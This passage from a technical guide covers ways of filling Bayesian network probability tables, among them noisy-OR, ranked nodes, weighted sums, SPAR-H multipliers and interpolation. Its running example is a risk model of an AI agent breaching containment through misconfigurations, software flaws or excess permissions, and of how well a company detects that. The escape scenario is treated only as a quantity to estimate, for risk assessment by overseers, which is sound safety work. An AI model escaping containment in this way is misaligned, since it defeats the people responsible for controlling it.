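Noisy-MAX extends noisy-OR to a child with ordered levels, such as no breach, a partial breach and a full breach. Each cause independently produces some level of the effect, and the child takes the highest of them. The calculation works with the probability of staying at or below a level, because the highest result is at or below a level only if every individual result is:

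P(effect ≤ level) = P(leak ≤ level) × P(result of cause 1 ≤ level) × P(result of cause 2 ≤ level)…

Suppose a misconfiguration leads to no breach with probability 0.70, a partial breach with probability 0.20 and a full breach with probability 0.10. For a software flaw, the corresponding probabilities are 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. If both are present and we ignore the leak, the probability of no breach is 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, and the probability of at most a partial breach is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. A partial breach therefore has probability 0.765 − 0.56 = 0.205, and a full breach has probability 1 − 0.765 = 0.235. With all four causes and a leak, the three-level breach requires 10 numbers instead of 32, which is fewer than the 16 in the original yes/no table.

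Under noisy-MAX, smaller effects never add up to a larger one. Henrion points out that if three diseases are each sufficient for moderate damage to a tree's roots, their combined effect is still moderate. An agent that gets onto the internal network by one route and obtains a password by another may be able to combine the two into a full breach, in which case noisy-MAX will give too low a figure.

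The rule could also fill the table for detection and response. The modeller would treat high capability, low safety effort, a small staff and low readiness as separate causes of poor detection, each with one level at which it does no harm. This would take 18 numbers instead of 162. But the weakest factor would set a ceiling on quality, so an excellent staff could never make up for poor readiness. The rule is therefore unsuitable if experts think strengths in some factors compensate for weaknesses in others.

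### Tests against experts and existing tables

Henrion tested these rules while building a network of about 30 variables for diagnosing root disorders in apple trees. A plant pathologist with ten years' experience had already filled in several of the probability tables directly. In one, he or she gave the probability of late-season growth as 0.1 with no known cause, 0.6 after a warm fall, 0.8 after late pruning and 0.9 after both. Noisy-OR gives 0.91 for the fourth probability, based on the first three.

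| Effect | Numbers assessed directly | Numbers under the rule | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-season growth | 8 | 4 | "almost identical for most purposes" |
| Fewer fine root hairs | 18 | 5 | largest gap 0.15, standard deviation 0.06 |
| Visible tissue damage, four levels | 54 | 10 | "very similar" |

The comparison shows how closely the rule can reproduce one pathologist's judgements where the modeller expected it to fit, but it doesn't test whether those judgements were right. The pathologist generally chose from 13 round values, with none between 0.5 and 0.7, so rounding may explain part of the largest gap.

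Pradhan and colleagues applied the rule on a larger scale, converting a teaching program on diseases of the liver and bile ducts into a network of 448 variables and 908 arrows. Each disease could be absent, mild, moderate or severe. By their formulas, a four-level variable with five four-level parents needs 3 × 4⁵ = 3,072 numbers in a full table and 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 under noisy-MAX, not counting the leak. They derived the link probabilities from the older program's ratings of 0 to 5, but still had to assess more than 560 probabilities for root variables and leaks. They had no set of full tables to compare with the result, so the project is better evidence of feasibility than of accuracy.

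When data are scarce, noisy-OR can be more accurate than an ordinary probability table. *Learning Bayesian network parameters from small data sets* (2001) estimated the parameters of HEPAR II, a network for diagnosing liver disorders, from a small set of real patient records. Diagnostic accuracy was 6.7% better with noisy-OR parameters than with ordinary tables estimated from the same records. Each link probability could be estimated from more of the data than a single row of an ordinary table could.

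Maaskant and Druzdzel tested elicitation directly with 24 students, who first played a simple computer game with four inputs and an outcome of success or failure. After 160 trials, each student described what they had seen in two ways, by filling in all 16 rows of the probability table and by giving the strengths of the inputs and the leak. The tables built from the strengths were slightly closer to the frequencies the student had observed, with an average distance of 0.238 against 0.257, but the difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.14). The game followed a DeMorgan gate, so the test favoured the gate. The gate also requires less work from the expert, with 21 questions for ten parents by the paper's count, against 1,024 for the full table.

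Zagorecki and Druzdzel (2013), in *Knowledge Engineering for Bayesian Networks*, wrote an algorithm that finds the noisy-MAX closest to a given conditional probability table and applied it to three existing networks. In two of them, noisy-MAX fitted as many as half of the tables surprisingly well, according to Vomlel and Tichavský (2014), in *On tensor rank of conditional probability tables in Bayesian networks*.

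In a broader search, Vomlel and Tichavský measured the rank of all 492 tables with at least three parents in 15 published networks. A table's rank is the number of simple multiplicative tables that must be added together to reproduce it. About 40% had a rank of 2 or less, with no entry off by more than 0.001, and about 75% had a rank of 6 or less. Tables of the same sizes filled with random numbers needed far higher ranks.

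A noisy-OR table has rank 2, because it is a constant minus a product. Tables built by some other rules, including noisy-AND, also have rank 2, so 40% is an upper limit on the share of tables that are exact noisy-ORs. Four of the 15 networks are parts of a single medical network, MUNIN, so the sample is less varied than it looks. The results suggest that experts and modellers seldom fill tables with arbitrary patterns, but a modeller still has to ask whether noisy-OR is the right pattern for a given table.

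### When causes reinforce each other or overlap

Causes have synergy when one makes another more effective. Suppose a misconfiguration exposes an internal service, and excessive permissions let the agent use whatever it finds there. Alone, the misconfiguration leads to a breach with probability 0.30, and the excessive permissions with probability 0.10. Together they lead to a breach with probability 0.70, but noisy-OR gives 0.37, which underestimates the risk.

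Overlap produces the opposite error, an estimate of risk that is too high. Suppose the agent tries to get out in only 30% of cases, but any fault is enough when it tries. Each fault then has a link probability of 0.30, and the probability of a breach stays at 0.30 however many faults are present, because they all depend on the same decision. Noisy-OR gives 0.51 for two faults and 0.76 for four, because it treats each extra fault as an independent chance of a breach.

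The effect of either error on the final estimate depends on how often the causes occur together. In the synergy example, if each fault is present independently in 10% of environments, both are present in only 1%. The overall probability of a breach is then 0.043, and noisy-OR gives 0.040. If the two faults always occur together, in 10% of environments, the true probability is 0.070 and noisy-OR gives 0.037. The second case matters in AI risk models because one factor, such as capability, often raises the probability of several faults at once.

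Studies of complete networks have mostly found that replacing experts' full tables with noisy-OR tables makes little difference to performance. Woudenberg and van der Gaag examined why in *Using the noisy-OR model can be harmful ... but it often is not* (2011). Their later analysis, *Propagation effects of model-calculated probability values in Bayesian networks* (2015), traces how noisy-OR values spread through a network. It shows that careless use can leave the output probabilities poorly calibrated, and identifies conditions in which modellers can reasonably use noisy-OR to save work even though its assumptions are false. A diagnostic network can tolerate an error in a probability if the leading diagnosis stays the same. A model that estimates the probability of a catastrophe has less room for error because its result is the probability itself.

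If experts expect synergy between two causes, the modeller can add their combination as an extra cause. For the misconfiguration and the permissions, an extra link probability of about 0.52 raises the probability of the effect when both are present from 0.37 to the correct 0.70. Yuille and Lu (2007) prove in *The Noisy-Logical Distribution and its Application to Causal Inference* that a model with enough such combinations, some of them acting as inhibitors, can represent any conditional probability table for yes/no variables. But a model with every combination needs as many parameters as the full table, so the method is useful only when experts can name a few important interactions.

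Recursive noisy-OR carries an interaction upwards without an explicit extra cause. Experts give a direct estimate for any combination they know to be unusual, and the rule calculates larger combinations from smaller ones. For three causes A, B and C:

P(ABC) = 1 − (1 − P(AB))/(1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(BC))/(1 − P(C)) × (1 − P(AC))/(1 − P(A))

If the estimates for pairs of causes follow noisy-OR, this method gives the same result as the ordinary formula. Suppose experts put the probability of a breach from a misconfiguration and a software flaw together at 0.60, where noisy-OR without a leak gives 0.44. Adding excessive permissions, with a link probability of 0.10, raises the method's result to 0.64. Ordinary noisy-OR gives 0.50 for all three causes because it doesn't use the experts' estimate for the pair.

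For overlapping causes, *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* proposes grouping the causes so that those in each group share one mechanism and one probability of a block. In the overlap example, all the faults would form a single group with a link probability of 0.30, which gives the right answer for any number of faults. The paper's own example has six causes in three groups, so it needs three link probabilities instead of six. Woudenberg, van der Gaag and Rademaker (2015), in *An intercausal cancellation model for Bayesian-network engineering*, deal with causes that cancel each other out.

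### Reasoning back from an effect to its causes

Noisy-OR also affects the conclusions a company draws when it reasons from a breach back to its causes. Suppose a misconfiguration and a software flaw are each present with probability 0.2, independently, and the other two faults are absent. The link probabilities and leak are the same as before. An alarm sounds in 90% of breaches and in 5% of cases without a breach. The table shows how finding a software flaw changes the probability of a misconfiguration.

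| What the company knows | Probability of a misconfiguration | After finding a software flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A breach occurred | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| An alarm sounded | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| No breach occurred | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| No alarm sounded | 0.155 | 0.156 |

In the first row, the flaw accounts for the breach, so there is less reason to suspect a misconfiguration. This pattern is called explaining away. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) set out the same four patterns for noisy-OR in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* and compared them with people's judgements about a fictional disease carried by mosquitoes. Their results suggest that people explain away less when they assume that the causes interact. An expert may therefore disagree with a noisy-OR network about an investigation because they assume an interaction, and it's worth asking them which one.

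Strong synergy can reverse the first row. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (1990) shows that explaining away occurs exactly when the probability of the effect with both causes, multiplied by its probability with neither, is less than the product of its probabilities with each cause alone. Noisy-OR always meets this condition, and in the breach example 0.45 × 0.02 is well below 0.31 × 0.22. But suppose a breach has probability 0.80 with both faults, 0.05 with only one and 0.02 with neither. After a breach, finding the flaw then raises the probability of a misconfiguration from 0.66 to 0.80. Investigators should search harder for the second fault, but noisy-OR would lead them to search less.

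Researchers disagree more about the third row, where the company learns nothing from the flaw. Agosta (1991), in *"Conditional Inter-Causally Independent" node distributions*, accepts this as a natural consequence of the rule. If a house has no paw prints, for example, learning about one cat doesn't help you judge whether there is another.

Under noisy-OR, if the effect is known not to have occurred, learning that one cause was present doesn't change the probability of the others. Norman Fenton and his co-authors regard this as a deficiency. A 2019 blog post about their work, *New research published in IEEE Transactions makes building accurate Bayesian networks easier*, uses the example of a terrorist organisation with three cells, where an attack becomes more likely as more cells show heightened activity. If no attack has taken place and two cells are known to have been active, one might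 conclude that the third was probably quiet, since activity in all three would very likely have led to an attack, but noisy-OR leaves the third cell's probability unchanged.

*An Extension to the Noisy-OR Function to Resolve the 'Explaining Away' Deficiency* (Fenton, Noguchi and Neil, 2019) proposes two repairs. One changes only the entry for all causes being present, which solves most of the problem and requires one extra number. In the breach example, raising that entry from 0.45 to 0.80 changes the third row of the table, so that finding a flaw when no breach has occurred now lowers the probability of a misconfiguration from 0.14 to 0.06. But raising the entry amounts to assuming synergy between the causes, so a modeller who believes they are independent should not change it.

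*Addressing the Practical Limitations of Noisy-OR* (Noguchi, Fenton and Neil, 2019) offers the other repair, which replaces the formula altogether. It turns the causes and the effect into ranked nodes (variables with ordered levels on a scale from 0 to 1) and makes the effect depend on a weighted average of its causes. The blog post calls this the complete solution, though it requires software such as AgenaRisk, whose maker supported the research. An average also understates the effect of a single strong cause when the others are weak. That may be reasonable for activity in terrorist cells, or for staffing and readiness, but it poorly describes a software flaw that is enough on its own to let an agent escape.

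## Scoring factors and combining them by weight

Noisy-OR suits causes that can each produce an effect alone. But strength in one parent of detection and response can partly make up for weakness in another. For a variable like this, a modeller can score each parent, combine the scores by weight and turn the result into probabilities. Experts then supply a few weights instead of the table's 162 numbers. Nuclear engineers estimate how likely operators are to make mistakes in a similar way, except that they start from a base rate of error and multiply it by factors that raise or lower it.

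### Ranked nodes

In *Using Ranked Nodes to Model Qualitative Judgments in Bayesian Networks*, Fenton, Neil and Galan Caballero divide a scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, one for each level of a variable. With three levels, low runs from 0 to 1/3, medium from 1/3 to 2/3 and high from 2/3 to 1. For each row of the probability table, software takes a weighted mean of the parents' scores and centres a normal (bell-shaped) curve on it. It then cuts the curve off at 0 and 1 and rescales it so that the area under it is still 1. The probability of each level is the area under the curve over that level's interval.

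Suppose safety effort is high and has a weight of 0.3, the staff is medium-sized (0.3), readiness is low (0.2) and capability is high (0.2). More capable agents are harder to detect, so high capability gets the low score. With each parent at the midpoint of its interval, the weighted mean is

0.3 × 0.833 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.167 + 0.2 × 0.167 = 0.467

A standard deviation of 0.1 then gives about 9% low, 89% medium and 2% high. This calculation simplifies the method by using midpoints. The full version averages over all the values each parent could take in its interval, which widens the curve and gives about 12% low and 4% high.

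Four weights and one standard deviation are enough to fill all 81 rows of the table, and the whole network needs 62 numbers instead of 219. Adding levels doesn't require more numbers. When a child node has three parents and every node has five levels, ranked nodes need 4 numbers and noisy-MAX needs 48, according to Laitila and Virtanen's *Advancing construction of conditional probability tables of Bayesian networks with ranked nodes* (2022). The full table would need 500.

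The modeller also has to choose how to combine the scores. Besides the weighted mean, Fenton and colleagues offer a weighted minimum, a weighted maximum and a mixture of the plain minimum and maximum. For the weighted minimum, the software calculates one average for each parent, in which that parent's score counts w times and the others count once. It then takes the lowest of these averages:

score = lowest value of (wᵢ × xᵢ + sum of the other scores) / (wᵢ + n − 1)

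This is the ordinary mean when every weight is 1, and it is close to the plain minimum when the weights are very large. The weights are therefore on a different scale from the 0.3 and 0.2 used above. The table shows the results of several functions applied to the same row, with the same standard deviation. Where the weights differ, safety effort and staff each have a weight of 3, and readiness and capability each have a weight of 2.

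| Function | Score | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 0.467 | 9% | 89% | 2% |
| Weighted maximum, weights 3 and 2 | 0.556 | 1% | 85% | 13% |
| Weighted minimum, weights 3 and 2 | 0.367 | 37% | 63% | 0.1% |
| Weighted minimum, all weights 10 | 0.244 | 81% | 19% | under 0.1% |
| Plain minimum | 0.167 | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% |

The probability of poor detection ranges from 1% to 95%, although the facts about the company are the same in every line. Changing the weights matters less, since equal weights would raise the result of the weighted mean only from 9% to 20%.

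#### Getting the function and weights from experts

Fenton and colleagues have experts describe a few extreme rows, then look for a function that matches. In one project, engineers said that very good testing staff with a very poor process would give "high" test effectiveness, and that the reverse would give "low". A weighted mean with a weight of 3 for staff and 1 for process fits both answers. When effort replaced process as the second factor, the answers fell, because good testers achieve little if they don't put in the time. Very good staff with very low effort now gave "low", and the reverse gave a result near "very low".

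The paper models the second case with a weighted minimum, again with weights of 3 and 1. With these weights, its formula gives scores of 0.5 and 0.3, the midpoints of "medium" and "low", so both rows are about one level too high. Weights of roughly 3 for effort and 15 for staff would give scores that match what the engineers said. Experts couldn't be expected to guess a weight of 15, so it's safer to show them the calculated rows than to ask whether the weights look right.

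Laitila and Virtanen note that the lack of exact guidelines can reduce this work to trial and error. In their procedure, the expert names the two most probable levels of the child for each extreme combination of its parents' levels. Software then finds the functions and weights consistent with those answers, and the expert settles each weight by looking at a single row of the table. If no function fits, the software reports which answers would have to change. The modeller can also divide the table into parts, each with its own function, weights and standard deviation.

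The strongest evidence for ranked nodes concerns the effort they save. At a telecoms company, engineers first filled in a table of 125 entries by hand. They kept going back to amend earlier answers, which often made the table worse. In the finished table, with medium-quality staff, the most likely test effectiveness rose from medium to high as process quality improved from very low to low, then fell back to medium as it improved further. Using a ranked node removed such reversals.

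Fenton and colleagues also report that one table for a node with five parents took 72 person-hours by hand, and even then the experts had filled in only 81 of its 324 entries directly. The same table took 6 hours with ranked nodes. For two whole models, they estimate potential savings of 84% and 93%. They had no correct table for comparison, so these figures don't measure accuracy.

Ranked nodes can also connect a hidden variable to measurements of it. If a company cannot observe an agent's capability but has three test scores, the modeller makes each score a child of capability and centres its curve on the true level. The modeller then chooses one number for each test, the variance (the square of the standard deviation). Fenton and colleagues use 0.001 for a fairly accurate indicator and 0.02 for a poor one, and regard an indicator with a variance above 0.1 as very weakly related to the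 hidden variable. This method assumes that the tests err independently. If all three share a flaw, such as questions that leaked into the training data, the network will understate the uncertainty about capability.

### The weighted sum algorithm

Experts often estimate a probability by imagining how a situation would play out, but some rows of a probability table describe situations they can hardly imagine. Das's *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* gives the example of a company with very high morale, almost no training and incompetent managers.

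Das's weighted sum algorithm uses only situations that experts find natural. For each level of each parent, the expert states which levels of the other parents would most likely accompany it. Das calls this a "compatible" combination. The expert gives the child's probabilities for each compatible combination, along with weights for the parents that add up to 1. Every row of the table is then a weighted average:

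P(child | y₁, …, yₙ) = w₁ × P(child | combination compatible with y₁) + … + wₙ × P(child | combination compatible with yₙ)

The number of rows to elicit is the sum of the parents' numbers of levels instead of the product. Three parents with five levels each need 15 rows instead of 125, and only 5 if their levels correspond, with very low matching very low and so on. For detection and response, the expert would fill in 3 to 12 rows, giving 10 to 28 numbers including the weights.

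Suppose the levels pair off, so that the favourable levels of all four parents go together, as do the medium and the unfavourable ones. The expert gives these probabilities of low, medium and high quality:

| Compatible combination | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unfavourable | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| All medium | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| All favourable | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The row from the ranked-node example has favourable safety effort (weight 0.3), medium staff (weight 0.3), and unfavourable readiness and capability (combined weight 0.4). The probability of low quality is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.38. The probabilities of medium and high quality are 0.315 and 0.305. With the same weights, the ranked node gave 0.09 for low, 0.89 for medium and 0.02 for high.

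The results differ so much because Das's algorithm averages probabilities, while a ranked node averages scores and places a single peak at the result. In Das's example, morale is very high, training and management are very low, and morale has half the weight. The algorithm gives a 40% chance of very low efficiency, a 40% chance of very high efficiency and a 3% chance of average efficiency. A ranked node with a standard deviation of 0.1 would give average efficiency a 68% chance. Two peaks make sense if one factor will dominate and the expert doesn't know which, while a single peak makes sense if the factors blend. Experts can usually say which they have in mind.

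Compatible combinations can mislead in a causal model because they describe what tends to occur together. Suppose the most capable agents mostly run at well-resourced companies. The expert pictures such a company for "high capability" and gives good detection a probability of 0.6, but pictures a weaker company for "low capability" and gives it 0.3. If capability has a weight of 0.2, raising capability from low to high while everything else stays the same increases the probability of good detection by 0.06, so the model wrongly treats more capable agents as easier to catch. The modeller can find this error by changing one parent at a time and checking that the child moves in the right direction.

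Das justifies the algorithm with a mathematical argument that the weighted average resembles the way people adjust an estimate from familiar reference points. Das doesn't test the algorithm against known tables, on the grounds that such tables seldom exist.

### Comparing the two methods in a software organisation

Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support*, compared the two methods at a Brazilian software laboratory with about 300 staff. One network of 16 variables estimated the value of proposed features for two applications, and another of 13 variables estimated the value of screen designs. Both methods used the same diagrams, probabilities for root variables and tables for variables with one parent, and differed only in the ten tables for variables with several parents. Two of the laboratory's staff acted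 as experts for each network.

The study first ran 15 hypothetical scenarios for which the experts had stated the result they expected. The weighted sum matched 13 and ranked nodes matched 8. All the misses were in scenarios where the experts expected a low value:

| Expected value | Scenarios | Weighted sum correct | Ranked nodes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Low | 9 | 7 | 2 |

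If "low" stood for poor detection, errors in this direction would make a system look safer than it is. But the choice of function may explain much of the result. In the feature network, a specialist had chosen the weighted maximum, which lets one strong factor raise the score, for all six tables. The elicitation also differed, because a facilitator sat with the experts for the weighted sum, while the experts filled in spreadsheets remotely for ranked nodes. The scenarios came from the model-building process, so they were not an independent test.

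Perkusich and colleagues then entered 16 features and designs that the teams had already discussed. Both methods ranked most of the teams' choices near the top, but the probabilities they gave differed much more than the rankings. The study measured this difference by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The median was 0.30 for features and 0.34 for designs. The largest distance was 0.89, for a design. The weighted sum gave that design a 70% chance of high value, while ranked nodes gave it a 95% chance of medium value. For all 16 alternatives, the probability of low value rounded to zero with ranked nodes but was between 3% and 77% with the weighted sum.

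A company that only wants to rank its safeguards might therefore reach the same decision with either method, but its estimates of the risk would differ.

Earlier studies had similar results. Perkusich and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Baker with one expert on software effort, in which the weighted sum was more accurate but ranked nodes needed less elicitation. They also cite work by Laitila and Virtanen in which ranked nodes reproduced many real tables well on average but depended heavily on the user's settings. In tests against interpolation methods, which fill a table from a few elicited rows, greater flexibility likewise required more elicitation.

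### Multiplying a base rate

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability of human error from working conditions. SPAR-H, a method developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, starts from a base error rate of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst rates eight conditions, including available time, stress, training and procedures, and multiplies the base rate by a number set by each rating. For an action, poor training triples the rate and good training halves it.

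Boring and Blackman traced most of these multipliers to THERP, an older method for nuclear power plants. An AI risk modeller can use the same form of calculation, but has no reason to think the values apply to AI.

Multiplication can produce a probability above 1, so SPAR-H has a correction formula. If M is the product of the multipliers, then

P = base × M / (base × (M − 1) + 1)

With a base rate of 0.01 and multipliers whose product is 100, plain multiplication gives a probability of 1, while the formula gives 1/1.99 = 0.50. The formula multiplies the odds, which are the probability of an error divided by the probability of no error. A base rate of 0.01 has odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying those by 100 gives odds of 100 to 99, or a probability of 0.50.

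SPAR-H applies the correction only if three or more conditions are adverse, so adding an adverse condition can lower the estimate. Two adverse conditions with multipliers of 10 each raise an estimate of 0.01 to 1. A third with a multiplier of 2 triggers the correction and lowers the estimate to 0.67. A modeller who borrows the method should use the odds formula in every row.

#### Logistic tables

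A table that multiplies odds in every row is a logistic table. Statisticians usually write it as a sum of logarithms:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

Here b₀ is the logarithm of the base odds, each x is 1 if its condition is present and 0 if absent, and each b is the logarithm of that condition's multiplier. A yes/no child with n yes/no parents needs n + 1 numbers, the same as noisy-OR with a leak.

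However, the two rules make very different assumptions about how factors combine. In the earlier example, a breach of containment had probability 0.02 with no fault, 0.31 with a misconfiguration alone and 0.22 with a software flaw alone. With both faults, noisy-OR gives 0.45. A logistic table multiplies the odds by about 22 for the misconfiguration and by about 14 for the flaw, which gives 0.86.

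Noisy-OR and a logistic table still give very different results for rare events. If the base rate is 0.001 and each of two causes alone raises the probability to about 0.01, noisy-OR gives about 0.02 when both are present, and a logistic table gives about 0.09. The choice between the rules therefore depends on whether the modeller judges that the causes reinforce each other. A single direct estimate of the probability with both causes present would usually show which rule is closer.

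Even multipliers may understate some combinations. *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors* (Groth) used factor analysis to identify sets of working conditions that together raise the probability of error by more than the net effect of the same conditions acting separately. The form of the calculation is also still open to question in the nuclear industry. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes the US regulator's newer method, and the regulator funded PNNL, a national laboratory, to evaluate the technical basis for the method's formula.

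#### The success likelihood index

SPAR-H has a fixed list of conditions. With the success likelihood index method, the analyst chooses the conditions, gives them weights that add up to 1 and rates each from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). The index is the weighted mean of the ratings, and a straight line converts it into the logarithm of the error probability:

log₁₀(P) = a × index + b

The analyst finds a and b from two tasks whose error probabilities are already known. *BN-SLIM* (Abrishami, Khakzad and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an index of 1 corresponding to an error probability of 0.6 and an index of 9 to 0.001. An index of 5 then gives a probability of 0.024. Each extra point on the index cuts the probability by 55%.

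The two calibration points largely determine the answer. The same paper quotes two other pairs from the literature, and the three lines give very different results in the middle of the scale:

| Calibration points (index: probability) | At index 4 | At index 5 | At index 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 0.6 and 9: 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| 4: 0.5 and 6: 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0071 | 0.0001 |
| 1: 0.15 and 9: 0.00001 | 0.0041 | 0.0012 | 0.00037 |

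These pairs belong to different applications, so they needn't agree. But at an index of 4 their estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, which is more than any plausible change in the weights could produce. Someone modelling loss of control has no record of catastrophes to take these points from, and would have to guess at least one. The line can also give probabilities above 1. With the second pair, it gives 35 at an index of 3, so a logistic curve through the same two points would be safer.

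### A test with data from an offshore evacuation

*A data-based comparison of BN-HRA models in assessing human error probability* (Abrishami, Khakzad and Hosseini, 2020) tested Bayesian network versions of these methods on 129 observations from a simulated evacuation of an offshore platform. The observations varied in visibility, the participant's training and the complexity of the situation. The study counted three kinds of failure: taking too long to reach the lifeboats, spending too long backtracking, and being injured by a hazard such as fire.

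One network learned its tables entirely from the data. The success likelihood index version kept its formula but took its weights and calibration points from the data. The other two networks used the fixed rules of SPAR-H and CREAM, which sorts working conditions into four broad bands of error probability. The last column combines each method's errors on the three tasks into one distance.

| Method | Slow evacuation | Backtracking | Hazard | Overall error |
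|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.18 | – |
| Learned from data | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.065 |
| Success likelihood index | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.157 |
| SPAR-H | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.430 |
| CREAM | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.790 |

SPAR-H and CREAM gave the same answer for all three tasks because their rules don't let a condition matter more for one task than for another. The study then repeatedly fitted the networks to three quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. The fully learned network did noticeably worse on the new cases than on the training data. The success likelihood index showed little difference, which suggests that a simple formula can keep a model from overfitting a small sample.

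Adding one irrelevant condition, equally likely to be good or bad, raised the overall error of the success likelihood index from 0.157 to 0.373. An AI risk model that includes every factor anyone mentions could become less accurate in the same way.

This was a hard test for SPAR-H and CREAM because the simulation had data on only three of SPAR-H's eight conditions and three of CREAM's nine. The study treated every level of the remaining conditions as equally likely. It also prints SPAR-H base rates that are a tenth of the correct values and reverses the rule for when the correction applies. The comparison therefore supports fitting weights to each task where data exist, but it provides little evidence about how well either method works as intended. It also doesn't show how accurate the success likelihood index would be with weights from experts alone.

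### Where weighted scores go wrong

A weighted mean lets strengths make up for a fatal weakness. Suppose low readiness means nobody is on call, so no alarm leads to any action. If the other three parents are as favourable as possible, the weighted mean for detection and response is still 0.70, and the ranked node gives a 63% chance of high quality. A weighted minimum with weights of 3 and 2 reduces this only to 16%. The modeller could instead use the plain minimum for the 27 rows with low readiness, which gives a 95% chance of low quality. The success likelihood index has the same problem because it is also a weighted mean.

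All these functions also assume that a change in a parent always moves the child in the same direction. Fenton and colleagues give workload as an exception, because too much and too little both reduce concentration. They handle this by adding a variable, with levels such as "normal" and "abnormal", that orders workloads by their effect. This fails if the order depends on another parent. For example, a monitoring tool that raises many alerts may help a large staff but overwhelm a small one, so the table would need separate parts for large and small staffs.

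Using one standard deviation for all rows forces experts to express the same uncertainty about every situation. They may be confident that a company with no strengths will detect little, yet have no idea how a company with both strengths and weaknesses will do. A standard deviation of 0.3 describes the mixed company reasonably well. At a score of 0.5, it gives a 27% probability of low detection, 47% of medium and 27% of high. But it lowers the probability of poor detection at the worst company from 95% to 60%, which understates the danger there.

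The standard deviation also strongly affects small probabilities. In the original row, the probability of poor detection rises from 0.4% to 9% to 19% as the standard deviation increases from 0.05 to 0.10 to 0.15. Experts who choose the standard deviation by looking at the most likely level may not notice how much it changes the probabilities of rare outcomes.

A ranked node with a weighted mean can fit the probabilities of rare errors badly. *Capturing cognitive causal paths in human reliability analysis with Bayesian network models* (Zwirglmaier, Straub and Groth, 2017) reproduces a preliminary table of expert estimates of the probability that nuclear operators misperceive critical data, depending on whether the interface, the workload and the training are good or bad. The probability is 0.000013 when all three are good and 0.56 when all three are bad. In a ranked node with a weighted mean,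 these two cases lie equally far from the midpoint of the scale, so a curve narrow enough to give 0.000013 in the best case would give 0.999987 in the worst, rather than 0.56.

Multipliers fit most of the table better. With multipliers taken from rows with at most two bad conditions, the odds formula gives 0.008 for a bad interface and high workload with good training, where the experts gave 0.011. But for the worst row, where all three conditions are bad, it gives 0.07 instead of 0.56, which is almost eight times too low. Poor training multiplies the error rate by 10 when the other conditions are good and by about 50 when they are bad, so no single multiplier can represent both. Asking experts directly about the worst row would correct the estimate by adding one number.

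## Filling a probability table from a few elicited rows

A modeller can calculate a whole table from a few anchor rows, which experts estimate directly. In the simplest version, experts estimate the child's probabilities for the best and worst combinations of parent states. Weights for the parents then determine where every other row falls between these two.

Suppose experts give detection and response probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% for low, medium and high quality in the worst case, and 5%, 15% and 80% in the best. The company in the weighted-score example has high safety effort, a medium-sized staff, low readiness and a highly capable agent. If each parent counts as 1 at its most favourable level, 0.5 at the middle level and 0 at its least favourable, the company's position between worst and best is

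0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.45

Mixing 55% of the worst row with 45% of the best gives 46/15/39 (low/medium/high). This distribution has two peaks, like those Das's algorithm can produce, which is wrong if experts think the factors blend. Both rows give medium quality a probability of only 15%, so any mixture of them does too. To avoid this, the modeller can either interpolate something other than the probabilities or elicit more rows.

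### Interpolating a curve instead of the probabilities

InterBeta, which Mascaro and Woodberry introduced in 2020, replaces each anchor row with a beta distribution. This is a curve on a scale from 0 to 1, and two parameters, α and β, set its shape. It can have one peak, lie flat or rise at both ends. Software finds the curve whose areas over three equal intervals match the row's three probabilities. It then interpolates the parameters, where W is the row's position:

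α = W × α(best) + (1 − W) × α(worst)
β = W × β(best) + (1 − W) × β(worst)

The worst row corresponds to α = 0.35 and β = 1.66, and the best row to the same values reversed. Interpolating to a position of 0.45 gives α = 0.94 and β = 1.07, which produces 38/33/29. This removes the dip in the middle but leaves the curve almost flat. *Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input* (Barons, Mascaro and Hanea, 2021) mentions the alternative of interpolating the curve's mean and variance, which gives 30/49/21 for the same company, with a clear peak at medium. The paper's experiments did not show which version fits better, so it makes sense to show experts a middle row from each.

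Both rows are much less certain than the ranked node's 9/89/2. The modeller chose the width of the ranked node's curve, whereas InterBeta takes the width from the experts' rows.

Experts can give the weights in ordinary language. Barons and colleagues suggest asking which factor matters most and then how important each of the others is compared with it. For detection and response, an expert might say that staff matters as much as safety effort, and that readiness and capability each matter about two thirds as much. Two anchor rows and four weights require 8 numbers instead of 162, which brings the total for the whole network to 65.

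If experts think a medium-sized staff is nearly as good as a large one, they can give each level of a parent its own weight, but the parents still act separately. Suppose again that low readiness means nobody is on call. With the other three parents at their best, the company's position is 0.8, and InterBeta gives 13/26/61, although no alarm would lead to any action. Experts could set the position of all 27 rows with low readiness to 0, but that would raise the probability of poor detection only to 80%, its value in the worst anchor, because every row has to lie on the line between the two anchors.

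### Adding anchor rows between the extremes

The Cain calculator, which comes from guidelines on managing natural resources, uses more rows. Besides the best and worst rows, experts give one row for each less favourable level of each parent, with the other parents at their best. For detection and response that makes 10 rows, or 20 numbers. Software works out what share of the gap between worst and best remains after each change, and multiplies the shares when several changes occur together:

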